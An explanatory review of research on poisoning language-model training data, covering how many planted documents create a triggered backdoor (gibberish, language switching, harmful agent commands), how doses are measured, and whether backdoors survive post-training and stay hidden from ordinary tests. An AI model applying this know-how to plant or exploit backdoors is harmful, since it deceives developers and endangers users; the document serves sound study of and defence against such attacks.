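# How Much of a Training Corpus Must Carry a Signal Before a Model's Behaviour Changes

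## What is being counted, and against what?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous collection of existing text, called its corpus. The model picks up facts, phrasing and habits from the corpus, so changing the corpus can change the model. Attackers, artists, website owners and the companies that build the models all try to do this. Estimates of how much of the corpus they must change range from 250 documents, in one much-cited experiment on planting a hidden response, to a large fraction of all the data. These estimates differ partly because the tasks differ, and partly because researchers divide by different totals and define success differently.

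### How a model learns from a corpus

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a passage, and an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually follows. When the prediction is wrong, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it, to improve performance. Quantity matters because a single document changes the weights very little, while a pattern that appears in many documents moves them the same way many times. The basic procedure treats sincere and planted documents alike, as tokens to predict. Image generators also learn from very large numbers of examples, which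 are counted in images.

Developers train models in stages that differ enormously in size. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the training data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering, and then a short stage taught the model to handle long documents. Post-training turned the model into a usable assistant, using example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers to compare, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs.

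The term midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than the first and more than the second. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, chosen dataset. Developers do it during post-training, and customers can do it later to adapt a finished model to their own purposes.

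A percentage of training data means little unless the reader knows which training stage it refers to. Olmo 3's midtraining data is about one fifty-ninth the size of its pretraining data, so the same document makes up a share about 59 times as large in midtraining.

### Who wants to change the data

An attacker poisons a corpus by placing text in it to change the model against its developer's wishes. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two aims. Some attackers want to reach the model's users by getting it to repeat a claim or recommend a product. Others want to damage the model, for instance by making it produce nonsense when certain phrases appear.

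Many attacks are meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A trigger might be an odd string of characters or an ordinary phrase. Backdoors worry developers because the model behaves normally without the trigger, so routine testing can miss them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires a successful backdoor to work at a high rate with the trigger and to leave the model's behaviour unchanged without it.

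Some owners of text and images also alter what a model learns from, by changing their own work. An artist may change pictures so that a model trained on them imitates the style badly. A publisher may insert distinctive marks, hoping to prove later that a developer used the material. The publisher needs only a trace that a test can detect and has no interest in changing what ordinary users see. Other owners serve junk text to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) points out that these owners decide only what their own addresses serve, while the corpus builder decides what to crawl, filter and admit.

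Owners who withhold their data make the training corpus smaller. They usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should not visit. This works only if the crawler's operator respects the file, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they collected academic PDFs. What the model loses depends heavily on how much other text about the same subject remains in the corpus.

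Unlike anyone else, developers control how much of the training data carries a signal, at what stage the model sees it, and how many times it is repeated. They can add synthetic documents, which are texts a model wrote for use as training data, or take material out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies removing individual tokens to control what a model can do. Developers working on safety generally want a change that holds in situations for which nobody wrote an example, which is a broader target than one response to one trigger.

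### Three measures of the same data

All of these parties want the model to learn, or not to learn, some signal, which can be a feature, claim, example or mark in the data. The document count is the number of documents that carry the signal. Corpus share is the fraction of the corpus that carries it, measured in tokens or documents. Topic share is the fraction of the data on the same subject that carries it.

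A source's share of a corpus can differ widely depending on whether it is measured in tokens or documents. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, scientific PDFs supply 13.6% of the tokens but only about 2.2% of the documents (83.8 million of 3.87 billion), because the average PDF has about 9,600 tokens and the average web page about 1,400. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together make up 0.04% of the mix by tokens and 0.11% by documents. Graf and colleagues' figure of 0.067% for Wikipedia is also correct. It matches Wikipedia's share of documents in the larger pool from which the Olmo team drew the mix.

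The gap between the share of documents that carry a signal and the share of tokens that do is wider when the signal is a short passage in a longer page. The comments that Graf and colleagues simulate average 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. One such comment makes an average web page a carrying document, even though only about 3.5% of the page's tokens carry the signal. Graf and colleagues therefore use both units. They count documents when they estimate what gets into a corpus. When they train models on known amounts, they use a "token poison rate", the fraction of pretraining tokens that come from planted examples.

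Copies also complicate the document count. Ettinger and colleagues repeated their highest-quality web pages up to seven times and dropped many low-quality ones, so a single web page can appear in training seven times or not at all.

Topic share can differ from corpus share by several orders of magnitude, because people write about some subjects far more often than others. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts medical terms in The Pile, a public text collection. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, and the names of specific medications are among the rarest. In an invented example, a corpus of one billion documents has a million on blood pressure and 500 on an obscure drug. Adding 250 documents on either subject gives a corpus share of 0.000025%, but the topic share is 0.025% for blood pressure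 and 33% for the drug.

Unlike the other measures, topic share has the weakness of depending on where somebody decides a topic ends. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics, and the 250 documents on the obscure drug would again be a negligible share of a category that broad.

### From 250 documents to a percentage

Converting between count and share requires the average document length. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens used to train their smallest model. Their largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the same 420,000 tokens made up 0.00016%, a share nearly 22 times smaller.

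The corpora differ in size because developers give larger models more data. Hoffmann and colleagues set out the reasoning in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model called Chinchilla. They asked how to spend a fixed budget of computation, which one can approximate as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model, mainly its weights) and D is the number of training tokens. A developer can spend the budget on a bigger model or on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow together, so that doubling the model means doubling the data. The usual summary is 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

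For anyone trying to hold a fixed share s of the corpus with documents of average length L, the number of documents required is

n = s × D / L

and under the Chinchilla rule D is 20 × N, so n rises in direct proportion to the size of the model. The table below applies this to a share of 0.1%, the figure that Souly and colleagues cite from earlier poisoning research. It keeps the document length at 1,680 tokens throughout.

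| Corpus | Tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model, Chinchilla rule | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla rule | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining mix | 5.93 trillion | 0.000007% | about 3.5 million |
| Llama 3-70B | 15 trillion | 0.000003% | about 8.9 million |

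The last row is a 2024 Meta model trained on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Many developers now do the same because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, extra training costs money once, while a smaller model is cheaper to run each time it is used. The research group Epoch AI's list *training tokens per parameter*, which runs to July 2025, gives 214 for Llama 3-70B and 554 for Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached roughly 1,900. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put recent models with downloadable weights at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, after growth of 3.1 times a year since 2022.

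(These ratios have a denominator problem of their own. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 15.5 training tokens per parameter if one counts all trillion of them, and 484 if one counts the 32 billion that are active at a time. The growth figure uses active parameters.)

A corpus can grow without the model growing. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model would need 160 billion tokens. At 1,900 tokens per parameter, it gets about 15 trillion, which dilutes any fixed number of documents 95 times further. An experiment at 20 tokens per parameter does not test that heavier dilution.

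An experiment that keeps the corpus at one size cannot show whether a model's behaviour changes because of the number of documents carrying the signal or their share of the corpus, since adding such documents raises both. To separate the two, researchers also have to vary the amount of other data.

### What counts as a change

Any claim that a certain number of documents is enough depends on which outcome counts as enough. The most sensitive tests measure the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, without having the model write anything. Graf and colleagues take two answers that are identical except for swapped names, such as Boeing and Airbus, and check which one the model rates as more likely. The score is the percentage of test cases in which the model gives the higher rating to the answer favoured by the planted data. This score can change while the model's written answers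 stay much the same.

Tests of visible behaviour also vary. The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears, but a test may be one attempt or several. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the model 32 attempts at each prompt and count a success if the behaviour appears at least once, a measure they call Pass@32. They report single attempts separately, as Pass@1. They argue for the looser measure on the grounds that a deployed system encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a harmful command, but one success in 32 would be close to useless to a developer who wants good behaviour every time.

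The difference is large. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

1 − (1 − p)³²

At p = 1% that comes to 27%, and at p = 5% to 81%. A behaviour that occurs in only one attempt in 20 can therefore appear as a success rate above 80%. The formula is only a guide, since prompts differ in how easily they trigger the behaviour.

Research on groups of people who coordinate changes to their own data defines how much data they need relative to a chosen target. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers a collective that controls a fraction α of the data and uses S(α) to measure how far the collective achieves its goal. It defines the critical mass as the smallest α at which S(α) reaches a target S\*. Raising the target either increases the critical mass or leaves it unchanged.

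### Thresholds and dose-response curves

Researchers sometimes use "threshold" to mean a dose below which nothing happens, but more often they mean a cut-off they have chosen on a curve that rises gradually with the dose. Souly and colleagues measure perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a piece of text. A perplexity of 50 corresponds roughly to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens. They compare the text a model writes with and without the trigger, and count a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the deterioration is noticeable at that level. The cut-off is sensible, but perplexity doesn't change abruptly there, and a stricter cut-off could require more documents.

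All-or-nothing scoring can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a planted response counts only if the model gets ten tokens in a row right, and each token is right with probability p. The success rate is p¹⁰, which is 0.1% at p = 0.5, 11% at p = 0.8 and 60% at p = 0.95. As p rises steadily, the score stays near zero and then increases sharply. Ettinger and colleagues faced a related problem when they evaluated small models, because some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. They used the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This measure is continuous, so it shows improvement before the test score rises above chance.

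A real jump would also appear on the continuous measure, between closely spaced doses and in repeated training runs. Few experiments include that many runs, because each dose may require training a model from scratch. If a team tests 50 documents and then 200, and only 200 changes the model's behaviour, the threshold lies somewhere between the two, and 200 is the smallest tested dose that worked.

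## How many documents does it take to plant a hidden response?

In the best-known experiment, Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents in the pretraining data of models of four sizes, and models of every size learned to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The result was surprising because earlier researchers had stated the amount of planted data as a percentage of the corpus, and even a small percentage of a large model's corpus is millions of documents.

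### Doses as percentages

The percentages usually cited come from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They tried to plant four behaviours. Three depended on a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the contents of the prompt (which might be private), and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a bias towards a certain product or false claim, needed no trigger and so would affect every user. With 0.1% of the tokens planted, every behaviour except compliance with harmful requests measurably persisted through post-training.

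Zhang and colleagues then lowered the poisoning rate for gibberish, the easiest of the four responses to plant, by a factor of ten at a time. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%.

Every model in this experiment was trained on the same amount of text, so each percentage was also a fixed quantity: 0.1% was 100 million tokens and 0.001% was one million. The results therefore don't show whether the share or the quantity matters. Planting gibberish in a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 150 million tokens if the share matters, but still only one million if the quantity does.

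Fine-tuning researchers had more often used small numbers of examples. Souly and colleagues cite *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), in which Wan, Wallace and colleagues used as few as 100 examples to make T5, an older Google model, treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), early backdoor studies, which predate modern chat models, commonly succeeded with tens of examples. But Souly and colleagues say none of the earlier fine-tuning studies they reviewed had examined the effect of changing the mix of clean and planted data.

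### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in each corpus. They ran each configuration three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

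They measured gibberish by its perplexity. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a model assigns to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. Ordinary prose scores low because each word narrows down the next, and random tokens score very high. Each model continued 300 passages of ordinary text with and without the trigger, and the attack succeeded if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50.

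The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250, and with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The models still wrote normal text when the trigger was absent.

The main comparison has a weakness because the model and the corpus grow together. A larger corpus might dilute the planted documents while a larger model learns more from each of them, and the two effects could cancel. Extra runs with the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models help address this by varying the corpus size fourfold while keeping each model's size fixed. Charts from Anthropic, the AI company that carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show that for each model, gibberish appears after roughly the same number of planted documents in all three corpora.

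In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the smallest dose that works lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, or 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. This falls within the range found by Zhang and colleagues, who expressed doses as percentages and saw a clear effect at one million tokens but not at 100,000. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training and used shorter documents. Their million tokens probably made up several thousand documents, which suggests that the figure of 250 depends partly on the length of Souly and colleagues' documents.

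### Changing the rate and crowding the batches

Gibberish is a crude behaviour because the model's output collapses. Souly and colleagues therefore tried one that leaves the text meaningful, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they resumed the pretraining of an existing model from its halfway point instead of training new ones from scratch. They used Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved during training.

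Souly and colleagues continued training for 300 updates to the model's weights, with a batch of 1,024 samples processed before each update. Planted samples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, depending on the run. At 5%, the model has trained on 300 planted samples after about six updates, while at 0.1% this takes all 300 updates. Runs that had trained on the same number of planted samples had similar attack success rates, even though the 0.1% runs had by then processed about fifty times as much clean text as the 5% runs.

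The share of planted samples in each batch made more of a difference. When they filled 50% of a batch instead of 10%, the model needed more of them to learn the response. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that learning requires a certain number of successive updates that include planted data, though they did not test this directly. Putting a hundred planted samples in one batch, instead of one in each of a hundred batches, reduces the number of such updates from a hundred to one.

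Another of their experiments suggests how many more planted samples can be needed when they are crowded into a few batches. They took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary training and trained them on batches made up entirely of planted samples. All three copies switched language at a high rate after four such batches, so it made little difference that the last copy had already been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. But four batches contain about 4,100 samples, many times the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish. The number of updates can't be the whole explanation either, since four were enough when they used only planted data.

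Planted documents should rarely share a batch when they are scattered at random through a large corpus. At Pythia's batch size of about 2.1 million tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens fills about 124,000 batches. With 250 planted documents, most likely no two will share a batch.

### The same test in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can test a much wider range of clean data quantities. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and the hundredfold increase in dataset size had little effect.

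Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 planted examples raised the success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. Harmful compliance took more examples in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in Llama. The researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

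"Little effect" is not quite the same as none. Souly and colleagues searched for a simple formula that fits the German results and arrived at

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

where n is the size of the dataset and m the number of planted examples. Solving for the number needed to reach a success rate a gives

m = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/a)] / ln(1/0.9)

The dataset size is inside two logarithms, so m grows very slowly. For a target of 80%, the formula gives 32 examples when n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000, an increase of about 17%. Both figures are lower than the 50 to 90 examples the experiments required, perhaps because the published constants are rounded. The percentage increase is more useful than either figure because it does not depend on the value 0.9. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, and their formula for Pythia does not include the dataset size.

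The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 planted examples to pass 80% at one learning rate and 90 at a rate 16 times lower. The order of the data also mattered. Llama could learn the response from 20 planted examples at the start of fine-tuning, but not from 20 that came after a long run of clean examples, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. The number of planted examples needed is therefore constant only for a given training recipe.

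### How constant is near-constant?

Anthropic's charts show that the pretrained models differed in ways the word "succeeded" doesn't convey. The table gives approximate readings from the charts for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The third column is the second multiplied by the number of planted documents.

| Model and dose | Training completed when gibberish appears | Planted documents met by then | Rise in perplexity at the end |
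|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, 250 documents | 75% | 190 | 240 |
| 2B, 250 documents | 45% | 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7B and 13B, 250 documents | 55 to 60% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| All four sizes, 500 documents | 20 to 25% | 100 to 125 | 355 to 460 |

At 250 documents, the smallest model learns the response later and more weakly than the others. If Souly and colleagues had required a rise of 300 instead of 50, 250 documents would have been too few for that model but still enough for the other three. At 500 documents the differences nearly disappear, so the evidence that the number is constant across model sizes is stronger there than at the better-known figure of 250. The variation at 250 also doesn't suggest that larger models need more documents.

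The gap between the tested doses limits the conclusion as well. The smallest sufficient number could be 110 at one size and 240 at another, and the experiment would report 250 for both. It is possible to work out how much growth this leaves room for. Suppose that the required number rises as Dᵏ, where D is the size of the corpus. Between the smallest and largest models D grew 21.7 times, while the requirement grew by less than 2.5 times (from more than 100 to at most 250). That gives

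k < ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.30

If the requirement were a fixed percentage of the corpus, k would be 1, which these results clearly rule out, but slower growth remains possible. If k were 0.30, the fastest growth these doses allow, going from 260 billion tokens to 15 trillion would raise the requirement from 250 documents to about 840, which is still a small number. That figure comes from an assumed formula, and nobody has tested it.

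The calculation assumes that the model grows along with the corpus. The pretraining experiment used at most about 40 tokens per parameter, in the runs with double data, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 1,900. For a model of fixed size, the pretraining evidence covers only a fourfold change in clean data. The fine-tuning evidence covers a hundredfold change, but fine-tuning starts from a finished model and takes far fewer updates. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow, and the largest model tested, at 13 billion parameters, is small by 2026 standards.

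### Later tests

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) later varied the amounts of clean and planted data separately in a software agent, a model that can operate other programs. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant an unwanted action, and counted a run as successful if the action appeared in at least 90% of tests containing the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. The planted share of the dataset was a poor predictor of success, as 750 examples failed even when they made up 49% of the data.

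This supports the claim that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The number needed can also vary widely with the behaviour, since GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch language from fewer than 100 examples. Near the boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%, so a single run at such a dose is very weak evidence. The share did affect whether the behaviour stayed hidden. When planted examples outnumbered clean ones, the models usually began to show the behaviour without the trigger as well.

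The number can also change with model size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needed at least 23 planted examples before the backdoor worked reliably, while one with 7 billion needed 15 or fewer. Larger models seem to learn the association from less data, which fits the idea that this efficiency partly offsets the dilution of planted documents in pretraining.

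*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor, contrary to the assumption that it can only weaken one or have no effect. The planted data was 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the same first name. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the fine-tuning data also included 100,000 ordinary number lists, whose prompts had other names or no name, the copy answered in German to 72% of test prompts that contained the original name and to none of the others.

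Longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the planted lists alone for just as many updates produced no German, and using twenty times as many planted lists produced at most 4%. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists supply a contrast. When every training example includes both a number list and the name, the model can't learn which of them goes with German. Adding number lists with neither the name nor the German influence leaves the name as the only feature that can explain the difference.

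Planting a hidden response still takes a minimum number of examples. In a related experiment, Clarke and colleagues planted historical bird names that push a model towards a 19th-century persona. When they cut the planted examples from 600 to 100 and kept the total number of examples the same, the share of responses in that persona fell from 77.3% to 7.7%.

These results bear on the Llama experiment, because Souly and colleagues matched every planted example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. The number of these matched requests therefore rose with the number of planted examples. The clean data they increased a hundredfold was unrelated to either, so their finding that clean data hardly matters applies only to unrelated examples. Even for those, the finding may not hold everywhere, since unrelated instruction data weakened the effect in Clarke and colleagues'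 experiments.

These studies all plant a specific response, and general damage to a model seems to behave differently. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed C × εᵃ, a smooth curve with no minimum dose. Both C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so the share alone does not determine the damage. Halder and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens, where a higher share always means more corrupted text, so their curve cannot separate the effect of the share from the effect of the amount.

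More complicated responses may need far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues planted that many in the pretraining data of three models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to make them produce a harmful command instead of gibberish. After post-training, none of the models produced the command in any test. Each result comes from a single run. Hu and colleagues also give no measurement from before post-training at this dose, so the models may have learned the response and then lost it, or never learned it.

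## Does the planted behaviour survive the rest of training?

The experiment that used 250 documents to plant a gibberish response tested models right after pretraining. Most people use models that have also gone through post-training, on data that developers select more carefully and outsiders can rarely access. A planted response affects those users only if it survives post-training.

### From the corpus to a working agent

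Hu and colleagues followed a planted behaviour from the pretraining corpus to a finished software agent. The behaviour was to issue a particular harmful command when a trigger appeared. They built three models on the design of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and trained each from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens, spread over about 500,000 documents averaging 200 tokens each.

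They then turned the models into command-line agents, which carry out requests by typing commands into a computer. The post-training data was clean and consisted of about 144,000 example answers to imitate, 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and 200 tasks for reinforcement learning. Finally, they gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, with 32 attempts at each.

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One is ordinary text that can occur naturally in a user's request, and the other is a rare string that someone would have to insert into the agent's input. The table shows the average success rate over three training runs after all post-training, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

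| Trigger | Model | Requests with at least one success in 32 attempts | Successful single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs naturally | 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 0.7% (0.0 to 1.7) |
| Occurs naturally | 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 10.9% (1.5 to 25.7) |
| Occurs naturally | 4B | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 50.9% (37.2 to 61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% (0.0 to 3.6) | 0.1% (0.0 to 0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) | 0.4% (0.0 to 1.1) |
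| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) | 1.8% (0.2 to 4.0) |

The 92.7% in the third row is the share of requests for which the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, it issued the command about half the time. With the rare string, it did so in about one attempt in 55.

If attempts were independent, a success rate of 1.8% per attempt would produce at least one success in 32 attempts for about 44% of requests. The measured figure is 10.5%, so the successes cluster on certain requests. On those requests, the command appeared in about 17% of attempts (1.8 / 10.5).

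Average success rises with model size for both triggers. The evidence is much stronger for the natural trigger, where the worst run at 4 billion parameters beat the best run at 1.7 billion. With the rare string, the range for the 1.7-billion-parameter model overlaps the ranges for both other sizes. The test requests also differed between the triggers, so the gap between the upper and lower halves of the table may not be due to the triggers alone. The form of the planted text mattered a great deal too, and these figures are for the more effective of two forms.

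Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean models on general benchmarks. Afterwards, they handled ordinary command-line tasks about as well as clean models did. Without the trigger, they issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

Post-training made the behaviour more frequent. For the largest model and the natural trigger, the success rate averaged 30.2% straight after pretraining, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. It rose to 92.0% after training on example answers, and the two later stages barely changed it. Hu and colleagues say the rate was lower at first because the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and replies. A low score straight after pretraining therefore doesn't show that the model failed to learn the association.

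The later stages weakened the response to the rare string by 20% to 41%, depending on the model. Both stages were short, and longer ones might have weakened it further.

### Smaller doses

Hu and colleagues also tested lower doses on the largest model, using the rare string and one training run per dose. At 0.01% of the corpus (50,000 documents), the finished agent issued the command at least once for 0.8% of requests. At 0.0005% (2,500 documents), it did so for 1.4%. The success rates for single attempts were 0.04% and 0.07%, respectively.

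These percentages correspond to about 8 and 14 requests out of 1,000, so the apparent improvement at the lower dose means very little. Hu and colleagues attribute it to noise in single runs. The effect seems real, since neither model issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. The drop from the full dose may look steeper than it is, because the 0.1% run they used for comparison scored 20.0%, the highest of the three runs at that dose.

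In further single runs, they trained the smaller models on smaller corpora, sized roughly by the Chinchilla rule. The next table shows the results of these and the 4-billion-parameter runs as the percentage of requests with at least one success in 32 attempts, again for the rare string and after all post-training.

| Model and corpus | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
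| 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4B, 100 billion tokens | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With the natural trigger, 250 documents produced no successes at any of the three model sizes, and 2,500 produced none in the two smaller models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, about 500,000 documents produced successes on 92.7% of requests. Nothing between 250 and 500,000 was tested in that model, so the smallest number that works could be almost anywhere in that range.

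Neither the number nor the share of planted documents easily explains the 20.8% result. The 4-billion-parameter model learned from the same number of planted documents and reached only 0.8%. The 1.7-billion-parameter models in the main experiment had ten times as many, at four times the share, and none scored above 9.4%. The shorter pretraining may have helped, or the result may be due to chance. Until someone repeats these runs, they cannot show whether a harder behaviour also needs a near-constant number of documents.

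### Why 250 documents were not enough

One reason is that Hu and colleagues used shorter documents. 250 of theirs contain about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 for the same number in the gibberish experiment. Their runs with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. Success rates in those runs were still between zero and 1.4%, so document length explains only part of the gap.

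Counting one success in 32 attempts doesn't explain it either, because that rule makes success easier. But the test is strict in requiring the agent to reproduce a particular command, whereas any kind of nonsense raises perplexity. A model could become much more likely to write the command but still score zero if it never wrote the whole command in 32 attempts.

Hu and colleagues' largest model issued the command for only 0.8% of requests at the 0.01% dose, which was ten million tokens of planted text. The rate was already 0.8% after the model trained on the example answers, before the later stages of post-training. Post-training might have erased a response that the models had learned, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, gibberish survived post-training with only one million tokens of planted text in a corpus of the same size.

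The difficulty of the behaviour is therefore the most likely main reason. Zhang and colleagues provide further evidence. With the same dose and the same post-training, up to 100% of responses to the trigger were gibberish, but compliance with harmful requests did not consistently increase.

The trigger still affected the models that Zhang and colleagues had tried to make comply with harmful requests. It often made their output incoherent, so the models had kept a link between the trigger and unusual text but had not learned to give useful harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were not capable enough to learn such a complex pattern. Safety training also works directly against harmful compliance, so the pattern's complexity may not be the whole explanation.

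Simple responses can survive much more dilution. *Gaperon* (2025) planted 25,600 samples for each of two triggers, one for switching to French and one for switching to German, in the training data of French and English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, more than seven times as many as any model in the gibberish experiment, and switched language in 89.6% to 99.3% of tests. The published rates do not separate results from before and after instruction tuning. The paper also did not test fewer samples, so it does not show whether fewer than 25,600 would work.

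In fine-tuning, too, models needed many more examples to learn an unwanted agent action than to learn a language switch. These results suggest that harder behaviours need more data, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show how much more. Nobody has increased the complexity of a behaviour step by step while keeping the model and training the same. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the amount of data needed grows with complexity, and Anthropic describes their result as one about simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours.

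Even Hu and colleagues' command is simple in that it is a fixed piece of text. They did not test behaviour that adapts to its context, such as an agent inserting a different flaw into each program it edits.

### How quickly a backdoor fades

A backdoor can also fade when training continues on clean text of the same general kind. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia until the trigger made it switch languages almost every time, then continued for at least 1,700 batches without planted data. The success rate fell slowly. Models with equal success rates at the start of clean training lost the response at different speeds, depending on how the planted samples had been mixed into the earlier training data. One model's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 batches. They compared only three mixtures and draw no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest.

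They also trained a nearly finished copy of Pythia on five batches of planted samples, then completed its original schedule with about 1,000 clean batches. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches. On such a curve, going from 100 to 1,000 clean batches reduces success by about as much as going from 10 to 100.

The poisoned model had also sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, and clean training removed this side effect much faster. For a while, then, clean training makes this backdoor harder to notice without removing it.

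Fine-tuning on clean data had a stronger effect in Llama. When Souly and colleagues put the planted examples at the beginning of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced harmful compliance to nearly zero. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports success rates above 90% in agents after thousands of clean examples, but those agents had learned the behaviour from fine-tuning data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, and the clean training was much shorter. Their persistence is therefore weak evidence of what remains of a small dose in pretraining.

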